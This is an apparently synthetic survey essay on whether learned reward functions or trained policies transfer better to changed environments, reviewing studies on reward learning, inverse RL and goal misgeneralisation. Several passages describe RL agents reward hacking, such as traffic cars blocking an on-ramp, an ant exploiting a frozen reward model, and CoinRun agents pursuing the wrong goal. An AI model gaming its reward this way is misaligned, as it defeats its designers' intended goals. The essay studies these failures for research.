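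### A policy library against a reward mapping

*Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) gave transferred policies a better chance, because they could keep improving in the new environment. The agents work through a long sequence of tasks and know the true reward and exact dynamics of each one, but their planning is limited. Before each move, an agent simulates a few hundred possible futures, each only a few steps long.

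A different reward can make up for that short horizon. In a small maze, an agent collects food that appears in one of three corridors and repairs a shelter that sometimes breaks. If food earns a large reward and a broken shelter brings only a small penalty, a bonus for visiting places it hasn't been to lately gets the agent to explore further than it can plan. If the shelter matters more, the bonus should be negative, so that the agent stays near the shelter. The researchers' method learns from past tasks which bonus suits each true reward. It uses this mapping to choose the starting bonus for the next task, then keeps adjusting it.

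In the maze, the researchers tested 100 sequences of 200 tasks, and the mapping did best whether tasks lasted 50, 200 or 500 steps on average. They also tried keeping the learned reward bonus from the previous task. This worked better than starting afresh when tasks averaged 50 steps but worse when they averaged 500, because a bonus that suited one task could be wrong for the next and take many steps to correct.

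Guo and colleagues compared the reward mapping with a policy-based method in a simulated computer network, where routers pass packets along and the goals are to keep delays, losses and power use low. They changed the weights of those three goals, the likely destinations of packets (which changes the dynamics), or both. The policy-based method keeps a library of policies from past tasks, picks one that seems to suit the new task, and improves it with experience. The reward mapping did best in all three cases. The policy library came second when only the goals changed, the case it was designed for. When only the dynamics changed, they had to give it a new rule for picking a policy.

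This is a fairer baseline than a policy that can't learn, but the win is still limited evidence about transferable goals. The reward agents also had a planner with an exact model of the new environment, so much of the adaptation came from planning and not from the reward. In the network, the learned reward had a separate bonus for every combination of packet destination and action. Guo and colleagues point out that such bonuses can represent any policy, so what the agents carried from task to task may have been closer to a policy than to a goal. The experiment is good evidence that experience with past tasks can help a short-sighted planner. But the agents knew the true reward throughout, so it is weak evidence about goals that nobody can write down.

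### Training the old policy on the learned reward

An engineer doesn't have to choose between the two routes, because the process that learns a reward usually produces a policy as well. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, tried using both. They learned rewards for simulated robot arms on one set of objects and reused them on others:

| Task | Objects for learning the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|
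| Pick up an object and move it to a goal | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turn on a faucet | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

The method starts from yes-or-no checks of the robot's progress, such as whether it has grasped the handle. The reward for a state in stage k is k + ⅓ tanh(D), where D is the output of a classifier trained to tell runs that got past stage k from runs that didn't. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a state in stage 1 scores between 0.67 and 1.33 and a state in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33, so a classifier error can't make an earlier stage score higher than a later one.

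Across five seeds, new agents trained on this reward did better on the new objects than agents whose only reward was the stage number. On the picking and faucet tasks, they did about as well as agents trained on rewards handwritten by experts. For picking, the researchers also took the policy trained while learning the reward and trained it further on the new objects. It improved quickly at first with every reward they tried, because it could already do much of the task, and it did best with the learned reward. In this case, both the old policy and the learned reward were useful.

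Mu and colleagues argue that rewards are more flexible than policies, because moving a policy from a two-fingered gripper to a three-fingered one is nearly impossible, while the same reward might work for both. This is plausible, but their tests varied the objects, not the gripper. The tests also don't show how the policy would have performed on the new objects without further training.

Without the stage checks, the learned reward couldn't train new agents on the new objects. Neither could a reward from GAIL, even when the researchers added the stage numbers to it. Yet on the original objects, both alternatives had produced policies that succeeded about as often as the full method's. As with the ant, a policy's success didn't show that its reward was good. The full method also requires someone to write the stage checks and run them in the target environment, and it is much easier to check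 whether a handle has been grasped than whether an answer is honest.

The structure of the policy also affects transfer. *FORM* (2025) divides a task into steps with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which part of the task the agent has completed. The agent had to visit two yellow checkpoints before going to a final location in the source environment, and four or six in the target environments. A single policy for the whole task failed in the targets, while separate policies for each step succeeded after some retraining from their old starting points. Both versions transferred the same kind of reward machine, so the difference came from how the policies were organised.

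### Which route did better

The table lists each study's changes separately because the result often depends on the change. "Full training" means training a new agent from scratch.

| Study | What changed | Which did better | Learning by the new agent | Learning by the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Nothing | RL² policy (MAML did worse than the reward) | One lifetime | Adapts during the lifetime |
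| Zheng and colleagues | Controls reversed | Reward | One lifetime of 50 short episodes | Adapts during the lifetime, but never trained on reversals |
| Fu and colleagues | Wall moved, or two legs disabled | State-only reward | Full training | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Gravity | Reward at least level | Full training | None |
| Luo and colleagues | Gravity and joint damping, on the ant | Policy | Full training | None |
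| Guo and colleagues | Packet destinations, goals, or both | Reward | Planning with an exact model, plus changes to the reward | Improves with experience |
| Mu and colleagues | Objects | No separate comparison | Full training | Further training on the learned reward |

Except in the network experiment, where the reward agents had an exact model to plan with, transferring the reward clearly beat transferring the policy only when the change made the policy's old actions wrong. Reversed controls, a blocked path and missing legs all did this. Under new gravity, the old actions still roughly worked, and a policy with no further training was hard to beat. These results fit the objection, raised against Russell's argument, that a change in dynamics hurts a policy only if it changes which action is best.

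No experiment has yet compared a new agent with the old policy when both train on the same learned reward, for the same number of steps, after a change as severe as the ant's. Mu and colleagues came closest, but their test used new objects, which probably left most of the policy's skills intact. For now, the ant result is good evidence that transferring a learned reward can be worthwhile, but much weaker evidence against transferring the old policy as well.

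## Experiments that train a new agent on a learned reward

In Luo and colleagues' ant experiment, the classifier that had trained an almost perfect policy was useless as a reward under new gravity. The change in gravity may not have caused this failure, because the reward might have failed to train a second agent even in the source environment. To check for this, researchers use the retraining test, in which they freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from random starting weights in the source environment, and score that agent by the true reward.

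Before claiming that a learned reward transfers, researchers should test whether it can train a new agent in the source environment. This is the easiest case, because the dynamics, states and goal are unchanged. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers usually judge a reward-learning method by the agent trained alongside the reward. If that agent does well and a new one does badly, they argue, the method has at most learned a policy and used the reward as a training aid. That is fine for someone who only wants the policy.

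A learned reward can fail the test because it is wrong, or because it is correct but too hard to learn from, like the reward at the end of the twenty-cell corridor. The new agent's score on the learned reward helps distinguish these cases. If the new agent matches the original agent on the learned reward but does much worse on the true reward, the learned reward is wrong. If the new agent does badly on both, it may have failed to learn.

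Successfully training a new agent in the source environment is also weak evidence that a learned reward will transfer, because a reward that only encodes a policy can train a new agent perfectly there. The advantages stored for each cell and button in the corridor example are such a reward.

### Atari games with the feedback switched off

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their reward model learned from demonstrations and from comparisons of the agent's behaviour, and it received new comparisons while the agent trained. This method beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games. They also froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them. Persistent reward hacking, where an agent scores highly through behaviour its designers didn't want, appeared only when the feedback was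 frozen.

Ibarz and colleagues took this result as support for keeping a human in the training loop, and for Atari they were right. But the result counts against reward transfer, because transfer means freezing the reward. A frozen reward model has to be right about everything a new agent might try. With live feedback, the model only has to be right about what the agent is doing at the moment, because an agent that finds a loophole soon loses comparisons for using it.

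### More practice for the original agent, worse new agents

McKinney and colleagues examined what makes these failures more or less likely, which the half-page Atari test had not done. They started with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. Its true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program compared pairs of 50-step fragments by applying the true reward, with random errors that followed exactly the pattern the learning method assumes. Unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward, but the method got 2,000.

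The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained, up to 8 million steps in total. For each training budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 retraining runs. As the original agent trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents did worse by the true reward.

The likely reason is a shortage of data on bad running. The comparisons arrived in 50 rounds of about 40. With a budget of 1 million steps, the robot practised for 20,000 steps between rounds, and the fragments ranged from bad running to good. With 8 million steps, it practised for 160,000 steps between rounds, and most fragments came from good running. The reward model therefore learned a lot about telling good runs apart but little about how a bad run turns into a good one. A new agent starts out running badly, which is the kind of running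 the model has the least data on.

McKinney and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and one of their results complicates it. In a grid of 10 by 10 cells with a reward in one corner, new agents did slightly better than the original ones, and training the original agent for longer did no harm. They suggest that in such a small world, the original agent either finds the best policy for the learned reward every time or explores too little for reward learning to work at all. The learned rewards in this grid drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, by a measure that ignores shaping and scale, but this didn't affect how well the new agents did.

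### High rewards in places the data don't cover

The mechanism is easier to see in another of their experiments, which used a grid of 20 by 20 cells that a wall divides into an inside and an outside room. A gap two cells wide connects the rooms, and the agent gets reward for staying inside. Over 20 seeds, some new agents trained on a single learned reward did much better than the original agents, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged the outputs of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

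The original agents performed about the same with one model or five, so their performance did not reveal the difference. Slow learning also cannot explain the failures, because the researchers computed the new agent's policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it.

The original agents mostly stay inside, so few comparisons involve the outside room. The data hardly constrain the network's outputs there, and some are high by chance. If the learned reward for an outside cell exceeds every learned reward inside, the best policy under that reward is to go to that cell and stay.

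Averaging helps so much because an agent seeks out the highest reward it can find, so its behavior depends on the largest overestimate rather than the typical error. As a made-up example, suppose the inside room gives a reward of 1 per step, and the model's output for each of 100 unvisited cells is an independent random error around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. There is then a 90% chance that at least one of those cells has an output above 1. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to 0.5/√5, or about 0.22, and the chance drops to about 0.04%.

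Real reward models share some errors, which averaging can't remove. McKinney and colleagues trained each model on a different random resample of the comparisons, which makes the errors less alike but can't add data about the outside room. They also warn that ensembles and shorter training for the original agent may not be the right remedies at a larger scale.

### Repairing the rewards from inverse reinforcement learning

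Sapora and colleagues found similar failures in rewards from IRL and attribute them to a shortcut in modern methods. Classical IRL fully trains an agent on each candidate reward before adjusting the reward, so every candidate goes through something like a retraining test. Modern methods such as GAIL alternate between small updates to the agent and to the reward. This requires far less interaction with the environment, but it no longer guarantees that the final reward can train an agent from scratch.

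Sapora and colleagues trained new agents on learned rewards for four simulated robots, all in the source environment. The rewards depended only on the state and were learned from 100 expert runs. On the ant, new agents trained on the standard IRL reward ended up with a negative return. On the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and the human-shaped Humanoid, they stopped improving well below the expert's level. Sapora and colleagues conclude that conventional IRL rewards fail consistently. That is a little too broad, because McKinney and colleagues report that a 2020 method by Ni and colleagues produced rewards that trained new agents to match the expert.

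Luo and colleagues had pointed out that the final classifier can no longer score learners early in training, and the repairs target this problem. Sapora and colleagues store the runs of all past versions of the learners and train the classifiers on the whole collection. They average the outputs of five classifiers, each paired with its own learner so that the five see different states. They also reset the learners to random weights, often at first and less often later, so that the classifiers have to score learners early in training again.

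The table gives the correlation between the learned and the true reward on the ant, in the states that the learner visited.

| Method | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard IRL with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Standard IRL with stored runs | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

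Resets helped most, and leaving them out undid most of the gain from the other repairs. A larger network didn't help, so the original network wasn't too small for the task. Correlation is only a rough measure of a learned reward's quality, because harmless shaping can lower it. New agents did much better on the repaired rewards when given enough training, which is more direct evidence that the repairs worked.

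To speed up learning on Walker and the ant, the researchers added a potential-based shaping term, with a neural network as the potential. They found the network by evolution, testing many random variations and moving towards the ones that worked best. They scored each variation by how fast a new agent trained with it improved on the learned reward. This took a lot of training. The search ran for 300 generations of 64 variations, or 19,200 training runs, though each covered only part of a full training.

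The obvious potential, the expert's own estimate of each state's long-run value, helped on the ant but slowed learning on the other three robots. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the estimate is accurate only in the states an expert visits, which would be the same problem as with HalfCheetah. With the evolved potential, new agents matched or beat the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on the ant they scored thousands of points more than with standard IRL. But shaping can't fix a wrong reward, and if the learned reward has a loophole, good shaping may just help agents find it sooner.

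Using thousands of training runs to speed up one makes sense only if runs take far fewer resources in simulation than in the target setting. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that in the real world, the search would probably use more resources than it saved. They have in mind a developer who evolves the shaping term in a simulator and then trains one agent in the real world.

### Transfer with the repaired rewards

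The transfer tests used simulated targets. In one test, a random action replaced the agent's chosen action 5% of the time. In the other, each robot had ten variants with different limbs and joint ranges. For example, the size of each of the ant's leg parts could range from 0.05 to 0.11. New agents trained in each target on the frozen reward. Agents trained on the repaired reward outperformed the transferred policy in both tests. Adding the evolved shaping term improved the results further, even though the search had never used the target environments.

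The transferred policy came from behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A cloned policy is never trained by acting in an environment, so it learns little about what to do in states the expert didn't visit. Random actions push it into such states, the situation Russell described in his 1998 argument for rewards. Its performance fell further when the limbs changed.

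A cloned policy is the weakest kind of policy baseline. The same IRL runs also trained policies by trial and error, and the resets gave some of them repeated practice from random starts. Sapora and colleagues didn't test those policies in the target environments, with or without further training. A policy that has practised recovering from its own mistakes would probably cope with 5% random actions better than a clone. The experiments are good evidence that IRL rewards can still work after moderate changes in dynamics once researchers repair the rewards, but they provide little evidence about whether a good policy would have done worse.

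### Rewards that work until the agent trains for longer

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed, hand-written reward and learn a correction to it from comparisons. One flawed reward scores a fleet of self-driving cars by the average speed of all traffic. The cars learn to block a highway on-ramp so that vehicles already on the highway can go faster.

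With McKinney and colleagues' results in mind, the researchers tested their corrected rewards by retraining agents on them in three tasks: controlling that fleet, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, and dosing insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. Over three seeds, the retrained agents came close to the best achievable performance on all three tasks. The researchers then kept training the agents for longer than they had during correction. The traffic agents did as well or better and the pandemic agents improved, but the insulin agents eventually got worse.

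They advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during reward learning. That works in the source environment, but nobody knows how many steps a new agent needs in a target environment. An ant that has lost the use of two legs, for example, may need many more than the original did. Checking the true reward would show when to stop, but only if the true reward were available in the target environment.

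The test was also easier than McKinney and colleagues'. For these three tasks, the study usually starts each policy from the weights of a reference policy, which imitates real lockdown decisions, an insulin controller or a model of human driving. If the retrained agents started there too, they avoided most of the mistakes an untrained agent makes, which were what exposed flaws in the HalfCheetah rewards.

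*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with the opposite gap in its data. The researchers froze a reward model for simulated robots when the agent switched from random exploration to its learned policy, so the model had seen plenty of clumsy behaviour but no skilled behaviour. The same agent kept training on the frozen model, so this wasn't a strict retraining test. In one of ten runs with the simulated ant, the agent exploited errors in the model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

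The effect on average performance was small and not statistically significant. But if the reward is meant to keep agents safe, I'd pay more attention to the one run in ten than to the average.

More capable agents may also find errors in a learned reward that weaker ones miss. McKinney and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues on hand-written rewards, in which larger policy networks sometimes scored higher on the written reward but lower on the true one. A developer who switches to a stronger agent should therefore test the reward again.

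### A wrong rule that still trains good agents

Another approach is to examine the reward function itself, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. In their simple grid world, the goal is a coloured block in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the block. They trained a network on the true reward values to predict the reward from the images before and after each of an expert's moves. This is far better data than people usually provide.

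The researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the network's output and found that the output depended little on the image from before the move. The network seemed to have learned a simpler rule, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if not. This rule gives the right rewards in the source environment because an agent standing on the goal block hides it. Tests on handmade images confirmed this guess. The network gave a reward of nearly 1 when the images had no goal block, and about 0 when the agent had just reached one of two goal blocks.

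New agents then trained on the learned reward in a version of the grid with a goal in both corners. The reward's values were now clearly wrong, at about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, yet the agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. An agent that reached a goal covered one of the two blocks, which reduced the number of visible blocks, so reaching a goal still earned the most reward.

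Something similar happened in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the reward much noisier, but new agents trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 with the display. Agents trained on the true reward also dropped, from 1,746 to 934. Each score is a single figure with no measure of spread, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little. The larger shortfall was present even with the display. In both Seaquest and Breakout, new agents trained on the learned reward scored only about 40% as much as those trained on the true reward.

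Inspection can therefore raise false alarms, and Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative for this reason.

In other cases, a wrong learned reward makes the agent fail even in the source environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe an agent that should water every tomato in a grid. They trained a reward model from scratch on 1,800 comparisons, and in many of these the preferred run was the one that visited more tomato squares. The model learned to give a reward whenever the agent was on a tomato square, while the true reward counts only the first visit to each. The resulting agent stayed at one tomato. Any test that scored the agent by the true reward would reveal this failure.

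The rule about visible goal blocks is more worrying because it worked in both the source and the first target. Michaud and colleagues describe, but didn't build, a target where it would fail. In that target, an object removes every goal block from the grid when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would train agents to head for that object, and their true return would be 0. Agents in the source could make a goal disappear only by standing on it, so the training data couldn't distinguish reaching a goal from making it disappear. Examples with no goal in view, or with two, would have contradicted the rule.

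## Does variety in the training environments help rewards more than policies?

More varied training images would have exposed the rule about visible goal blocks, which is the basic argument for learning a reward in many environments. But a policy trained in many environments also has fewer shortcuts, so variety could help policies as well as rewards.

The answer depends largely on what varies. Environments can differ in dynamics, such as gravity or the wiring of the corridor's buttons, and in appearance, such as colours and backgrounds. They can also differ in what counts as good behaviour, for example if a coin sometimes lies at the end of a level and sometimes halfway along. A simulator can produce thousands of environments that differ in dynamics and appearance but always reward the same behaviour.

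### A reward learned from many game levels

Procgen is a set of 16 video games that automatically generate levels with different layouts and backgrounds. Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick used it in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, a project for the 2020 AI Safety Camp. For each of four games, they recorded one run on each of 2,000 levels, using agents from all stages of training. They used 1,500 of each game's runs to learn rewards and the other 500 to test them.

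The method, T-REX, learns from ranked play. It takes short fragments from two runs and trains a network to give the higher total reward to the fragment from the better run, whether or not that fragment was itself better. The experiments varied the number of training runs from 9 to 1,000, with five random seeds for each number.

The learned rewards scored the better fragment higher fairly often, but their correlation with the true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative. New policies trained on them did very badly. The learned rewards were negative at the start of a run and rose later, even in test levels. The network seemed to have learned little more than to give later moments higher rewards, and the team suspected that it used the backgrounds to tell early moments from late ones.

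Giving the method the true score of each fragment helped a lot. But in Fruitbot, where an agent gains points for fruit and loses them for eggs and ice cream, the learned reward went up for fruit and still didn't go down for eggs or ice cream. Adding more bad runs didn't fix this.

This is weak evidence, because the write-up is an unfinished draft without result plots, and the team hadn't ruled out a bug. Still, the improvement came from better information about what was good, not from more levels. If lateness coincided with success in every level, adding a thousand more of the same kind would not have removed the shortcut.

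### Two injured ants and a third

In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) varied the dynamics instead. They learned a reward from experts controlling two simulated ants, each with different legs disabled, then used it to train an agent to control an ant with another pair disabled. They did the same with HalfCheetah.

The idea is that the legs move differently in each ant while the torso moves in much the same way. One network compresses the states from both sources, and a separate network for each source reconstructs them. A classifier is then trained to distinguish experts from learners using only the compressed states, and its output shapes the reward. This should make the reward depend more on what the two ants have in common.

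The table gives the returns as a percentage of an expert's return in the same body, calculated from the published averages.

| Robot | Method | Source bodies | New body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Compressed states | 82% and 89% | 53% |
| Ant | Adversarial IRL | 58% and 43% | 17% |
| HalfCheetah | Compressed states | 87% and 79% | 63% |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial IRL | 51% and 29% | 35% |

Gui and Doshi point out that their method's raw scores are about as high in the new bodies as in the source bodies, or higher. This comparison makes the result look better than it is, because experts scored far higher in the new bodies than in the source bodies.

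The gap between the two methods is more informative. Both learned from the same two sources, but adversarial IRL simply pooled the states. The way a method combined the environments therefore mattered a great deal, and seeing two of them was not enough. The experiment has no version that learned from a single ant, so it doesn't measure what the second one added. It also provides almost no evidence about policies, because the only plain policy baseline, a behavioural clone, never learned to walk. It scored 43 and 71 in the source ants, where experts scored about 3,300, and 57 in the new ant.

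A further test changed the task as well. In the two source environments, a robot arm fed a disabled person, who was modeled differently in each. In the target environment, the arm had to scratch an itch on someone's forearm. New agents trained with the learned reward scored −3.8 on average, compared with −1.2 for an expert and −10.1 for the best rival method. These agents also received the true reward at the end of an episode, so they didn't depend on the learned reward alone. Both tasks require moving the arm precisely to a point on a person's body, so the change in goal was smaller than it sounds.

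### Choosing the next environment by regret

In theory, two experts can be enough to learn a reward that transfers if the dynamics of their environments differ sufficiently. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the yes-or-no test for sufficient difference with a graded measure. But demonstrations take people's time, so it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration.

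The rule uses regret, the return that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. The learner doesn't know the true reward, so it averages over candidates:

1. Use the demonstrations so far to give each candidate reward a probability.
2. In each available environment, find the best policy for the probability-weighted average of the candidates.
3. Work out how far that policy falls short of the best policy under each candidate, and average these shortfalls using the same probabilities.
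4. Pick the environment with the largest average shortfall, watch the expert there, update the probabilities and start again.

In symbols, the learner picks the environment T that gives

max over T of [ min over π of Σ P(R) × (V*(T, R) − V(T, R, π)) ]

where P(R) is the probability of reward R, V* is the best possible return and V is the return of policy π. The policy in step 2 achieves the minimum because a policy's return is linear in the reward.

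Kleine Buening and colleagues work through a small example in their conference slides. Candidate 1 has a probability of 0.3 and candidate 2 has 0.7, with a discount of 0.9. In the first maze, one policy earns the best possible return under both candidates, so the regret is 0 and watching an expert there would teach the learner nothing. In the second maze, the learner's policy is best under candidate 2 but earns nothing under candidate 1, where the best return is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. The regret is 0.3 × 0.28, or about 0.085, so the learner picks the second maze. (The slide gives 0.06, which doesn't match its own formula, but the choice is the same.)

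The rule ignores uncertainty that would never change what an agent should do. It also avoids impossible mazes, because every policy has zero regret in a maze where none can succeed. If the largest regret falls to zero, the average reward leads to optimal behaviour in every environment on the list, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other environments.

The researchers tested this in a maze with three goal squares and some lava, where an expert walks to the nearest goal. The learner could add or move obstacles, and it watched two runs in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. With a single fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal. Randomly placed obstacles also failed to reveal all the goals, and some of them shut the expert in. Even eight random mazes that left the expert free to move weren't enough, because the expert could keep choosing the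 same goal. Moving obstacles changes the dynamics, but the learner gained new information only when the change affected where the expert should go.

For larger problems, the learner can't compute probabilities over all rewards, so it learns a separate reward from each environment used so far and treats these as equally likely candidates. Its best guess is a state-only reward learned from all the environments together, with a separate shaping term for each. In a continuous maze, with five expert runs in each environment, this reward improved as environments were added and levelled off at about 65% of expert performance after 25 runs. Ordinary adversarial IRL, trained on runs from a single environment, barely improved with more runs.

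### Policies that train in many environments

Domain randomisation, the standard way to give a policy variety, draws an environment at random for each training episode and trains the policy to raise its average return. Suppose each of the corridor's two wirings comes up half the time. A policy that sees only its current cell can't tell which wiring it has. Always pressing right earns 0.9 with one wiring and 0 with the other, for an average of 0.45. The best such a policy can do is press at random, which earns about 0.65.

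The adaptive policy that tries right first and then left if that fails averages 0.855. Retraining on the correct reward in each corridor gives 0.9, so in this example a policy with memory loses very little by not retraining.

Training policies in many environments has had mixed results. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, and reported that training on enough levels for long enough produces a policy that is nearly optimal on all levels. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) examined catastrophes, which matter more for alignment than average scores do, and found that a standard method called DQN still failed to avoid them in new grid worlds after training in 1,000 others.

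### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin on the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy stays competent in the new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

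The number of coins collected can hide the problem, because many coins lie along the agent's route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63% better than a crude program that runs and jumps to the right. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The 100,000 levels varied widely in layout and appearance, but running right was always the correct behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

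Small amounts of variety don't always work so well. Langosco's team also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then spread the cheese over a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Appearance can also mislead agents. Those trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, since colour and shape had always gone together in training.

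CoinRun is a strong argument for transferring rewards only if the reward is correct. An agent still receives the true reward for getting the coin wherever it lies, so a new agent trained with moved coins could learn to get them. A reward learned from an expert's runs in the original levels lacks this advantage, because a reward for going right fits those runs as well as a reward for getting the coin does. Retraining on a reward for going right would produce another agent that runs past the coin.

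The experiment hints that learned scores make this sort of mistake. The training method used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic isn't a reward function, but it learned from the true reward. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent and the critic had learned different wrong goals in the same training run.

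*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes using regret to choose training levels for policies as well. An agent that always runs right has almost no regret in a standard CoinRun level but a lot in a level where it misses the coin. Training on high-regret levels should therefore concentrate on the rare levels where the intended goal and its stand-in require different behavior. In that study's experiments, nearly all the policies did well on levels where the two goals agreed, whatever the training method, so testing on more of those levels wouldn't have revealed which policies had the wrong goal.

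### Did the policies simply see less variety?

Learned rewards may look better only because researchers compare them with policies trained in a single environment. The robot experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues partly test this. They built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. The environments differed in the walls of a continuous maze, and in gravity and body features for three simulated robots. Each method learned from 50 expert runs, all in one environment or spread over five (ten for the maze).

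The table shows average returns in the test environments, scaled so that 100 is expert performance and 0 is random behaviour. The single-environment policy comes from GAIL, and the other comes from RIME, an imitation method designed to learn from several environments.

| Task | Reward: one environment | Reward: several at random | Reward: several chosen by regret | Policy: one environment | Policy: several at random |
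|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 | 17 | −52 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 | 34 | 53 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 | −6 | −11 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 | 110 | −4 |

Variety helped the learned rewards. The benefit of choosing environments by regret was less clear on the robots than in the maze. Random choice did slightly better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

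Unequal variety in the training environments doesn't explain all of the reward's advantage. When the reward and the policy each had only one training environment, the reward still did better in the maze and on HalfCheetah. But new agents were trained on the reward in every test environment, while the policies had no further training, so that advantage may come from the extra training.

When both methods learned from several environments, RIME's policy did as well as the reward on Hopper, even without that practice. Hopper is the most useful comparison in the table because on the other three tasks RIME did worse than random behaviour even across the demonstration environments. It had failed to learn those tasks, so its test scores on them are little evidence about transfer. The researchers suggest that their environments differed from one another more than those in RIME's original study.

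The Swimmer results also count against the sceptic's argument, but in a different way. The GAIL policy was trained in only one environment and still outscored every learned reward, and a behavioural clone scored higher still, at 130. Apparently the changes in gravity and body hardly altered how the robot should swim, so training in varied environments could add little.

A reward and a policy trained with equal variety don't necessarily transfer equally well either. Zheng and colleagues trained their reward and policies on the same tasks, which varied the value of the objects but never the controls, yet the reward did better when the controls were reversed. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) also varied the agents' goals, by giving them different commands in ordinary language. Rewards learned from the commands transferred to new tasks and new visual environments,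 whereas a policy learned directly from commands did poorly. It seems plausible that when a new command changes what counts as good behaviour, a reward is easier to generalise than a policy, provided the agent has time to learn.

Variety can also improve a policy through its reward. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can train in a few environments but gets only a final score from many others. For example, a client might report how well a security test went on a private network but not share the logs. Their method, GERS, trains policies with altered rewards in the few training environments, then keeps the rewards whose policies score best in the other environments under the original reward.

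On simulated robots with new dynamics, the resulting policies did about as well as domain randomisation, which had full access to both sets of environments, and better than ordinary training on the few environments. But GERS transfers only the policy to the new environment, not the altered reward. Each round also continues from the best policy so far, so the results don't show that the final reward could train a new agent from scratch.

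A direct test of the sceptic's argument would vary the number of training environments for both reward learning and policy training, use a policy with memory, and allow both methods the same amount of training in the target environment. It would also need to vary dynamics, appearance and the correct behaviour separately. The CoinRun results suggest that 2,000 levels in which the coin has been moved could matter more than the other 98,000 training levels.

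## Evolving and meta-learning reward functions: the procedure and its difficulties

A search over reward functions can use information that demonstrations lack. An expert's runs through the original CoinRun levels don't show whether the reward is for getting the coin or for going right. Researchers can tell these two rewards apart by training an agent on each one in levels where the coin has been moved, then counting the coins each agent collects.

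### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto posed the general problem in 2009, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Someone has a learning algorithm, a distribution of environments, a set of candidate reward functions and a fitness function F, which scores what an agent did. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

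Here h is the history of an agent that starts untrained in a randomly drawn environment and learns there from R alone. Only the search uses F.

Fitness itself would be the best reward for a perfect learner, but real learners are slow and short-sighted, so they often achieve higher fitness with a different reward, such as the small bonuses for progress in the twenty-cell corridor. Singh, Lewis and Barto tested candidate rewards exhaustively, but according to Zheng and colleagues, they found only simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects.

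Zheng and colleagues' own search found more elaborate reward functions. In one task, an invisible goal is placed somewhere in four rooms and stays there for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encourages the agent to visit new places until it finds the goal, and from then on to go straight back to it. New agents learned faster from this reward than from the true reward, even with a standard bonus added for reaching rarely visited places.

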